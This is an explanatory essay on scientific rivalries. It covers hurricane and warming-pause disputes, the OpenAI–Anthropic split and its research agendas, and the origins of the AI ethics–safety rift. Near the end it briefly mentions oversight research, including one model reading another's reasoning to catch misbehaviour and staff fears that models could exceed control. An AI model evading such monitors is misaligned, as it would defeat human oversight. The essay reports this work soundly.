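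Both sides conceded something. The team agreed that it was uncertain whether any past change in hurricanes had exceeded natural variation, a weaker claim than Emanuel and Holland had made. It also agreed that warming would probably make hurricanes stronger on average, and that the most intense storms would more likely than not become more frequent. Landsea had earlier called the expected strengthening tiny and possibly exaggerated. The team accepted that growing coastal populations and more valuable property had caused most of the rise in hurricane damage, as Pielke and Landsea had argued.

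The records alone could not settle the dispute. Past Atlantic hurricane activity correlated equally well with the temperature of the tropical Atlantic and with how much warmer it was than the rest of the tropics (0.79 in both cases). If activity depends on the Atlantic's own temperature, it will rise by about 300 percent by the late twenty-first century. If it depends on the difference, it will hardly change, because greenhouse gases warm the other tropical oceans too. Detailed models did not support the 300 percent rise.

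Knutson, Emanuel and others, this time without Landsea, published a new assessment in two parts in 2019 and 2020. The second part, *Tropical Cyclones and Climate Change Assessment* (Knutson, Camargo and colleagues, 2020), covers projections.

| Expected change | Knutson and colleagues (2010), by about 2100 | Knutson and colleagues (2020), for 2°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum wind speed | +2 to +11% | about +5% |
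| Rainfall rate near the centre | about +20% | about +14% |
| Strongest storms | more frequent, "more likely than not" | about 13% larger share of all storms |
| Total number of storms | −6 to −34% in models | a fall in most studies, but experts disagree |

The two columns are for different amounts of warming, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But the central estimate for wind is about the 5 percent that Landsea mentioned in his letter, and the experts became more confident in it.

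The evidence on past changes now favours Emanuel and Webster's group more than it did. In its most recent full report, in 2021, the IPCC judged it likely that major hurricanes had become a larger share of hurricanes worldwide over four decades, though it had low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of hurricanes. By 2026, scientists routinely estimated how much warming had added to the rain or wind of a particular storm. The least settled question was still whether the total number of storms would rise or fall.

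### "Seepage" and the warming pause

The argument about a "pause" in global warming involved organised political attack much more than personal feuds. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot, partly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Temperatures rose more slowly over the following years, and opponents of climate policy said global warming had stopped. The pause, or "hiatus", also became a major subject of research from about 2012. It prompted two special editions of *Nature* journals, and the IPCC discussed it in its 2013 report.

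In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists had let their opponents influence how they described and studied the climate. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist, gives two signs of seepage in a summary on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World. Scientists adopt language or assumptions that began outside the field or with a few dissenters, and in doing so they depart from their usual standards without good reason.

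He suggests three ways this could happen. Scientists whom opponents call alarmist may play down a danger to avoid fitting the description. Because a loud minority gets so much attention, they may wrongly think most people disagree with them. And they may believe propaganda affects other people but not themselves. Psychologists have studied all three effects outside climate science, but those studies do not show that the effects changed what climate scientists did.

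The main evidence is that scientists responded differently to fast and slow warming. Warming had been unusually fast in the fifteen years to 2007, but few scientists treated this as a puzzle. When warming slowed, they wrote dozens of papers about it. Some of the papers opened with the question of why temperatures had not risen even though greenhouse gases had. Climate scientists had long known that temperatures don't rise in step with greenhouse gases every year.

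Even when the climate is warming steadily, a decade can show no warming by chance. Suppose the climate warms by 0.17°C per decade, and each year's temperature differs from the trend by a random amount, typically 0.1°C. About one decade in sixteen would show no warming. Over fifteen years, the chance drops to about one in 450. Real temperatures tend to stay above or below the trend for several years at a time, so slow periods are more common than this. Choosing an unusually hot year as the starting point also makes a pause easier to find.

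Richard Betts, of the UK Met Office, denied that there was an asymmetry. He pointed out that scientists had studied short-term variation in the 1990s, and that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 explained some of the fast warming, because its cooling effect soon wore off. Betts also said that governments had begun asking for forecasts a decade ahead to help them adapt. Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* that Betts had looked at the wrong years, and that the demand for forecasts was irrelevant to seepage. The second reply is weak, because if governments were paying for research on the next ten years, scientists had a reason to study a slow decade whether or not anyone was attacking them.

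In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) defended the slowdown as a real event. The slowdown was also a scientific problem, because temperatures had risen less than most climate models had simulated. The eleven co-authors included Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer, whom contrarians had attacked for years, which makes it harder to believe that only intimidated scientists took the slowdown seriously. Lewandowsky could answer that people don't notice such influence on themselves, but that would fit almost any behaviour, so it can't count as evidence.

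Both groups could be right about the numbers, because they were partly using different comparisons. In a post on RealClimate (2015), Lewandowsky, James Risbey and Naomi Oreskes compared the slow periods with trends since the middle of the twentieth century and found that the slow periods were not unusual. When they started the comparison in 1964 or 1976, the slow periods fell at the lower end of the range, though not consistently at its extreme. Fyfe's group mainly compared the slow years with the faster warming just before them and with the models.

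They also agreed that the research had been useful. Lewandowsky accepted that it had improved knowledge of how temperatures vary from decade to decade, and that it had revealed no flaw in the basic theory of warming. Fyfe and colleagues said it had improved understanding of measurement errors and of what drives the climate. The dispute was courteous, and Fyfe's group thanked Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes for commenting on drafts.

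In 2015, NOAA scientists led by Thomas Karl corrected the ocean temperature data, partly because buoys had replaced many ships and recorded slightly lower temperatures than ships did. The corrected data showed little or no slowdown in warming. Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, accused the agency of altering data for political reasons and subpoenaed its internal communications. NOAA denied the accusation and defended the work.

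Contrarians probably influenced the word "pause" and some of the urgency. It is harder to show that they diverted research, because nobody has identified what these scientists would otherwise have studied. Later events also weaken the claim of a lasting asymmetry. Temperatures jumped far above the trend in 2023 and 2024, and scientists soon published many papers on why warming had been so fast.

### Caution in climate projections

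Scientists who fear that opponents will call them alarmist may also make their projections too mild. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for this in *Climate change prediction* (2013) by comparing earlier IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models projected. Temperatures mostly stayed within the projected range, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tended to err "on the side of least drama".

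Brysse and colleagues give an example of how an attack could encourage this. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and even another government scientist implied that this was "Chicken Little" research. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. The attack made NASA more cautious about announcing results, though they do not show that it changed which results NASA looked for.

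They also interviewed scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that climate scientists' best guesses were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports. The ozone chemist Neil Harris recalled that the fossil fuel industry had vilified Santer, lead author of the chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report that attributed warming to humans. Harris thought this had made later authors more careful. Both men were describing what they thought had influenced their colleagues, so their evidence is fairly indirect.

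The best-known case of caution concerns the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The authors knew that some glaciers had recently sped up, but they left out further acceleration because they did not trust the models of ice flow. Several told the interviewers that this was their best judgment at the time. In 2021 the IPCC gave likely ranges that reached about one metre under high emissions, so the earlier figures look too low. But a lack of usable models explains the omission at least as well as fear of critics does.

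Brysse and colleagues think that scientists already distrust dramatic claims because they value restraint, and that political attacks push them further in the same direction. They do not put most of the blame on the attacks, because the IPCC draws scientists from many countries and the pattern began before the attacks spread far outside the United States. They also point to geologists who resisted the idea that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the answer.

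The pattern rests on a few comparisons, mostly of sea level and ice, and the slowdown is a case where models projected too much warming. Oreskes also co-wrote "Seepage", so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Adaptation as an awkward subject

Adaptation means preparing for a changing climate, for example by building sea defences or moving homes away from the coast. In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), four policy scholars argued that people who wanted emissions cuts had long avoided the subject. In 1992 Al Gore called adaptation "a kind of laziness". Campaigners feared that people who believed they could adapt would see less need to cut emissions. Some people now make a similar argument about AI, that attention to one risk distracts from another.

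The scholars mainly complained that this narrowed the problem. The UN climate treaty treated adaptation only as a response to changes caused by greenhouse gases, but many people were already in danger for other reasons. In parts of the Philippines, the sea was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Cutting emissions would not stop the pumping. The scholars also cited an estimate that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 even without climate change, and climate change would add at most 7 percent.

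Others confirm that the subject was unpopular. Richard Klein, an adaptation specialist, told Pacific Standard that the subject had been "politically incorrect" because people thought it meant giving up on emissions cuts. Gore later admitted that he had thought adaptation took away from prevention but had changed his mind, according to *The Economist*, as quoted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*.

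This is better evidence about politicians and campaigners than about researchers. The IPCC (2007) found that research on what adaptation could achieve was less developed than research on cutting emissions, but a taboo is only one possible reason. Adaptation depends heavily on local conditions, which makes general results hard to reach, and the treaty gave governments more reason to pay for work on emissions. The four scholars also wanted more attention for a subject some of them had worked on for years.

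Research on adaptation grew anyway. Wise and colleagues (2014) described a shift in priorities from studies that made the case for emissions cuts to planning adaptation itself, as the world looked less likely to stay within 2°C of warming. Opponents of emissions cuts were as active as ever, so the shift probably owed less to any easing of the hostility than to visible damage and the demands for help that poorer countries had been making since at least 2002.

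## When a group walks out and founds a rival: OpenAI and Anthropic

Landsea, Emanuel and Holland could argue about hurricanes for years because none of them needed the others' money or computers. Colleagues in one laboratory share a budget, machines and managers, and when they stop trusting one another, some may leave together. In a split, a group leaves to found its own organisation, journal or conference, as Weldon and Pearson did with *Biometrika*. The best-known split in AI came at the end of 2020, when a group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic.

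People who leave as a group take skills that none of them has alone, such as the ability to train a very large model. The new organisation can therefore start quickly, and at first it does much the same research as the old one. But its founders have to tell recruits and donors why the world needs a second laboratory. The obvious reason is what the founders disliked about the first, so one disagreement among many in the old organisation can become the main purpose of the new one, while the old one loses the people who were arguing for that purpose.

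Money makes leaving easier. Collins observed that groups tend to split soon after they win new patrons, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded AI safety work.

### What OpenAI was for

OpenAI itself began partly as a rival to Google. Elon Musk, one of its founders, has said that he fell out with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, over whether it mattered if machines replaced people, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014, and Musk says he wanted a counterweight. This account comes mostly from Musk, and Page has said little publicly about it. OpenAI might have been founded even without the quarrel, since Sam Altman, later its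 chief executive, emailed Musk in May 2015 to suggest that somebody other than Google should build advanced AI first.

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk left in 2018, and the next year OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. Musk later sued, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had abandoned the founding aims. OpenAI denies this and says Musk had wanted to control a for-profit version himself. Drew's *Elon Musk’s Legal War With OpenAI’s Sam Altman Set for Showdown* describes the dispute on the eve of a trial in Oakland, California. Some researchers who left OpenAI in 2020 also disliked the commercial turn, but the lawsuit is about what OpenAI owed its founders and donors, not why those researchers left.

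### The plan to involve governments

Two investigations reconstruct the split. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* published theirs in March 2026, and the Greek news site To Vima republished it. Kevin Roose's appeared in *The Atlantic* that September and draws on more than 150 interviews and on internal emails. 龙 summarised Roose's investigation in detail for Chinese readers in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Both investigations depend heavily on anonymous insiders, many of whom have a stake in how the story is told.

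In early 2016 Dario Amodei was an AI researcher at Google. He shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had published a critique of MIRI's plans in 2012. Brockman often visited. One day he argued that the makers of AI should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei thought the government should hear first. Brockman came to see this disagreement as the core difference between the two companies. He reached that view years later, with hindsight, but they did disagree about secrecy before Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016.

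The first bad feeling that Hagey and Jin report dates from 2017, when Musk, then the main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to list what each employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10 and 20 percent of its 60 staff, in a way Amodei thought was needlessly cruel.

That autumn, a policy adviser Amodei had hired gave a talk on how OpenAI might coordinate AI companies and eventually help governments reach an international agreement. According to Hagey and Jin, the talk gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to governments. When he was asked which governments, he named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered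 resigning.

Roose's sources called it the "Countries Plan" and described an auction. In 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take such a powerful technology from private companies, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese report of the article, adds that the plan began as an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI also called a similar account in the *New Yorker* "ridiculous".

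In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that the plan would speed up an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would damage OpenAI's moral standing. The email is unusually good evidence of motive because it is about policy and he wrote it privately, to the people concerned, three years before he left. Whatever he felt about Brockman personally, he already objected to what he thought Brockman wanted to do.

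### Brockman and the language project

When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised. Amodei later learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job, which Amodei felt conflicted with the first promise. (On a literal reading, Altman could have kept both.)

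The quarrel soon affected who could work on what. Alec Radford, a researcher, had started the work on language models that became the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join. Dario Amodei, the research director, refused. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. To Vima reports that Radford was mortified to find his preferences used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

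This was plain gatekeeping on what turned out to be the company's most important project, but it doesn't seem to have changed the project's direction. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, both with Amodei as a leader. After he left, Brockman worked on GPT-4, which continued the same line of work.

Amodei also felt that he received too little credit. He told people that Altman played down his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss OpenAI's charter, to which Amodei had contributed more. In 2018 he was asked to check a slide, and was angry to learn from the request that Altman and Brockman were about to meet Barack Obama without him. These grievances were about who represented the company in public, whereas quarrels over scientific discoveries are usually about who published first. Nobody disputed who had written OpenAI's papers. In November 2019 Altman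 made Amodei vice-president of research and told the board that he would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed not to criticize projects that others believed in and he didn't. So the two men were also arguing about which research deserved support.

A few months later, Altman accused both Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who said she didn't know what he was talking about. Altman then denied naming her as his source, and the Amodeis shouted at him. In March 2020, Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating procedures to get her way. Altman, who had read the review beforehand, thought it "tough but fair". She rebutted the review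 point by point, and Brockman at one stage offered to withdraw it.

Many colleagues found the Amodeis' circle hard to work with. Former staff told Roose that its members had private channels on Slack, the company's messaging system, and that Dario Amodei tended to end arguments by appealing to safety. OpenAI still encouraged staff to share research openly, but he pushed for reviews of whether publication might be dangerous and kept much of his team's code private, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article in *The Information*. People worried about dangerous knowledge have a reason for such secrecy, but it also made the team a camp within the company, and colleagues outside the team could not easily judge whether the worries were justified.

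### Leaving, and the memo

In 2019 Amodei thought about moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who led research on how models improve with size, suggested founding a company instead and taking the safety-minded people along. By 2020 there were seven prospective founders.

The two investigations differ on Amodei's conditions for staying. In Roose's account, he asked for several things, including a veto for the safety team over new products, and expected Altman to refuse. Hagey and Jin report that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and that Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. These demands don't cleanly separate concern about safety from a grudge. The veto sounds more like the first and the refusal to work with Brockman more like the second, but someone who doesn't trust his managers to keep a safety promise has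 good reason to ask for power instead.

The two sides called the negotiations "the divorce". The departing group could recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks, after which neither company would hire from the other for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. That promise is a reason to give less weight to the polite explanations of the split that appeared over the next few years. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), for instance, reported that Amodei had wanted to build a more trusted model, but included little about the people he had left.

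During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies, such as OpenAI, believed they would improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. "Public-good" companies would study safety and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. In the memo, he recast three years of specific complaints as a general difference between two organisations. His mix included products, so Anthropic's founders accepted selling AI but disagreed with OpenAI about the proportions.

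Anthropic then became much more commercial than its founders expected. In 2021 Amodei imagined a laboratory of about 50 people. By 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares in New York, it had thousands of employees, and it closed the day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. In February 2026 Amodei had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

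### Distrust or safety?

In June 2026 Amodei explained why he left OpenAI in a filmed interview with Emily Chang for Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit*, and some have taken this to mean that distrust, not safety, drove him out. SunkenCiv's forum post *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) dates the interview to 10 June. Business Today (2026) quotes him as asking why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of the longer recording, also gives distrust and dishonesty as his reasons.

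He gives two reasons, a different vision and a lack of trust, and doesn't treat distrust and safety as competing explanations. In another interview, reported by The Decoder, he said he had left because he no longer believed the leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He added that people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. If so, distrust mattered because the people he distrusted controlled the safety decisions. A researcher who thought AI was harmless, or who trusted the leaders enough to keep arguing for safety from inside, might have stayed.

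Altman and OpenAI don't accept this picture. OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to comment to Reuters on the rivalry between their chief executives. Some OpenAI employees told Roose that the Amodeis were power-hungry, and hypocritical for warning about AI while speeding up the race. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* points out that Hagey found plenty of evidence that those who left cared about safety, and also evidence of slights and power struggles.

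The order of events suggests that both safety concerns and personal conflict played a part. Amodei was concerned with safety before the fights over Brockman, credit and Altman's promises. In June 2016, while he was still at Google, he and five others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read list of research questions about accidents in machine learning. The fights probably do more to explain why he stopped trying to change OpenAI and left than why he cared about those questions.

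### What the leavers studied before and after

If the split changed the research agenda, the work of Anthropic's founders should look different after 2020. They had worked on three main lines of research at OpenAI.

Several of Anthropic's founders had studied how language models improve with size. In 2017 Amodei wrote an internal essay arguing that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues, measured how a model's size affects its "loss", which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and training, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is roughly the number of adjustable weights in the model. Making the model ten times larger therefore cuts the loss by about 16 percent, and a hundred times larger by about 30 percent. The curve was so regular that a laboratory could use small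 models to estimate how much a much larger one would improve, which made it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on GPT-3.

They had also worked on learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgments when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI, with Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each clip a score. If clips A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so a two-point lead gives A a chance of about 88 percent. The robot then practised whatever scored highest, and it learned to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons. By 2020 OpenAI was using the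 method to train models to summarise text.

The third line of research was interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, led a team at OpenAI that traced how small groups of neurons in image-recognition networks detected curves, dogs' heads and cars.

At Anthropic the founders continued all three and extended two of them. In December 2022 they published constitutional AI, a variation on learning from human feedback. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replaced human judgments about harm in training the reward model. People still judged helpfulness. The method needs far less human labour, and anyone can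 read the principles, but it depends on how well the model understands them.

Interpretability changed most. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers trained an extra network to describe the activity of a small model as a combination of many "features", only a few of them active at once. Most of these features matched something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. In May 2024 the researchers used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted millions of features. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. When they increased its activity, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

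| Line of research | At OpenAI before the split | At Anthropic afterwards | By other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 | The Claude models | Baidu found similar curves in 2017; DeepMind revised the laws in 2022 |
| Learning from feedback | Backflips, 2017; summaries, 2020 | Constitutional AI, 2022 | OpenAI's models for following instructions, January 2022; DeepMind's rule-based chatbot, September 2022 |
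| Interpretability | Image networks, 2020 | Features in Claude, 2024 | OpenAI's features in GPT-4, June 2024; DeepMind's public set of features, July 2024 |

The founders therefore took with them a research agenda that predated the quarrel. For the first two years, the titles of their papers were very similar to those of OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's safety work and the Superalignment team

OpenAI kept working on alignment after Anthropic's founders left. Christiano also left in January 2021, but to found a separate non-profit. Jan Leike, who had worked on the backflip study at DeepMind, joined OpenAI that same month and led its alignment research. A year later OpenAI used human feedback to train models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a small one to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT came out of this work. OpenAI published comparatively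 little on interpretability until 2023, so the departures seem to have left a gap there.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike. Human feedback works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may not be able to once AI systems are much more capable than humans. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning such systems. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured as of July 2023.

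The team's best-known experiment used weak models in place of human supervisors. The researchers trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those imperfect labels. GPT-4 did much better than the smaller model. When the researchers adjusted the training to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. But the method did worse at predicting which answers people would prefer. People supervising a far more capable system may also make different mistakes from those a small model makes.

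In November 2023 Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the board. Sutskever soon said he regretted it, and Altman returned within days. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode found that it arose from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team ten months after forming it, saying it was spreading the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was much more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it.

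Leike went to Anthropic, where he said he would work on how people can supervise stronger systems, on training strong models with weak ones, and on automating alignment research. The Superalignment team had worked on the same questions, so this research continued, though much of it moved to the rival. The earlier split had made the move easy, because a safety researcher who fell out with OpenAI in 2024 could apply for a job at a well-funded laboratory instead of having to raise money and found one, as in 2020.

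OpenAI has continued to publish safety research. In December 2024 it described training models to reason about written safety rules before answering, and in 2025 its researchers tested whether one model could catch misbehaviour in another by reading its reasoning. But the mistrust has also returned. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

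### What would have happened anyway

DeepMind is the best available guide to what such a laboratory would have studied without the quarrel. Its researchers had similar money, computers and training, and they took up two of the founders' three subjects at about the same time. In September 2022, three months before Anthropic published constitutional AI, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback and 23 written rules. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 described a model that graded answers against written instructions. Other laboratories evidently also had the idea of training a chatbot on explicit rules, though letting the model do most of the judging was a larger step.

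Interpretability is the research area that the split most likely changed. Anthropic gave it people and computing power for years before it had any commercial use. Anthropic's lead was short, since OpenAI published its large study about two weeks after Anthropic's and DeepMind published its own about ten weeks after. A small independent group published a very similar method for finding features a few weeks before Anthropic's 2023 paper, but that group built on what Anthropic had written about the problem in 2022. Olah's team might have done the same work at OpenAI if it had stayed, perhaps with fewer people. My guess is that the split brought this research forward by a year or two and made it larger.

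Amodei could also have left without founding anything. If he had gone to DeepMind in 2019, the same distrust would have led only to one researcher moving between existing laboratories. Turning the quarrel into a new organisation required Kaplan's suggestion, willing colleagues and investors. The organisation then hired hundreds of researchers, many of them for safety work.

Anthropic may also have changed what its competitors do. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, because it amounts to racing to build the most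 capable AI that the company believes it can control. How much the new safety research should count in the split's favor depends on how much the split sped up the rest of AI development.

### A faster race

Reuters examined the rivalry in a June 2026 story, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) and Daily Sabah published at greater length. Anthropic trained its first chatbot in early 2022 and held it back, it later said, to do safety research. OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could, according to four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, about three and a half months earlier than it had considered. Anthropic began selling its own chatbot in March 2023.

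A few months mattered because ChatGPT set off a rush of investment that made every laboratory hurry. The rivalry also made the two companies' research more alike. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to models that reason step by step before answering, because OpenAI had done well with them. OpenAI later put more people into its coding product after Anthropic's succeeded. Collins would expect well-funded rivals to work on different things, but customers seem to have led these two to work on similar ones.

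Hostility explains only part of this. Two companies on good terms would also have competed for customers, and Google was working on chatbots too. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study rushed and did poorer work without knowing who their rivals were. But the Reuters account suggests that Anthropic's origin mattered, since a rumour about former colleagues changed OpenAI's plans within days.

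### Rivals who sign the same statements

Altman and Amodei are still on bad terms. At a summit in India in February 2026 they declined to join hands for a photograph, and Altman called Anthropic's advertisements about OpenAI "deceptive". Later Amodei accused Altman of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and told staff that OpenAI was "mendacious". But the companies have also cooperated on safety, and in the summer of 2025 each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models and published the results.

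In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter, put the number at about 1,337 and said they included senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In September Amodei said "we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed his call, although Musk was also fighting Altman in court. Their public support for a slowdown led four consumers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal pact to slow their products' improvement (Linford, *AI's pacing pact meets its first antitrust test*, 2026).

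The shared call did not necessarily end the old disagreement. In October Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI in return for its benefits, and that a gap with Anthropic over regulation remained (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Signing a statement is also easier than giving up a lead. But if personal hostility controlled what the two men supported, they probably would not have backed this call together.

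By November the sharper arguments were inside each company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarised an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. Some employees of both companies feared that their unreleased models were too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning. Some wanted to halt all training of new models, while others were confident that people could keep control. Some Anthropic staff now had much the same suspicion about Amodei that had led his group to leave OpenAI six years earlier.

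## How AI ethics and AI safety became hostile camps, and who sided with whom

In December 2020, the month Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its research team on AI ethics. AI ethics and AI safety became hostile camps over the next few years, even though Gebru and Amodei had both come to distrust the people who decided what their companies did with large language models.

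### Different worries before any quarrel

The two fields started from different problems. In 2014, Moritz Hardt and a colleague founded a workshop on fairness in machine learning because algorithms were starting to influence who got a loan or waited for trial in jail. Most of their peers assumed that algorithms, unlike people, were unbiased. Hardt said people "thought it was silly to work on this" (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*).

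Elon Musk funded some of the first large grants for AI safety. In January 2015, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with Jaan Tallinn and others. Tallinn later became Anthropic's first lead investor.

Gebru had a view on which concerns about AI mattered before she worked in AI ethics or AI safety. In 2016, as a doctoral student in computer vision, she counted six Black people among the 8,500 attendees at the main machine-learning conference. She wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers. The disagreement over what to study therefore predates her dispute with Google by at least four years, and her post did not attack anyone in AI safety.

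Both fields were then on good terms with the companies. Google and Microsoft sponsored the fairness workshop in 2016, and by 2019 DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter were also sponsoring the conference that partly grew out of it. OpenAI and DeepMind employed safety researchers.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, so they wrote a paper together with Margaret Mitchell, who led the Google team with Gebru, and several others. They called it *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* because, in their view, a language model repeats patterns in text without knowing what the words mean. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks in the draft:

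- Training large models uses a lot of energy. The draft cited an estimate that one automated search for a better network design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide.
- Nobody can check billions of words of training text for racist or sexist language, and the text mostly reflects rich countries.
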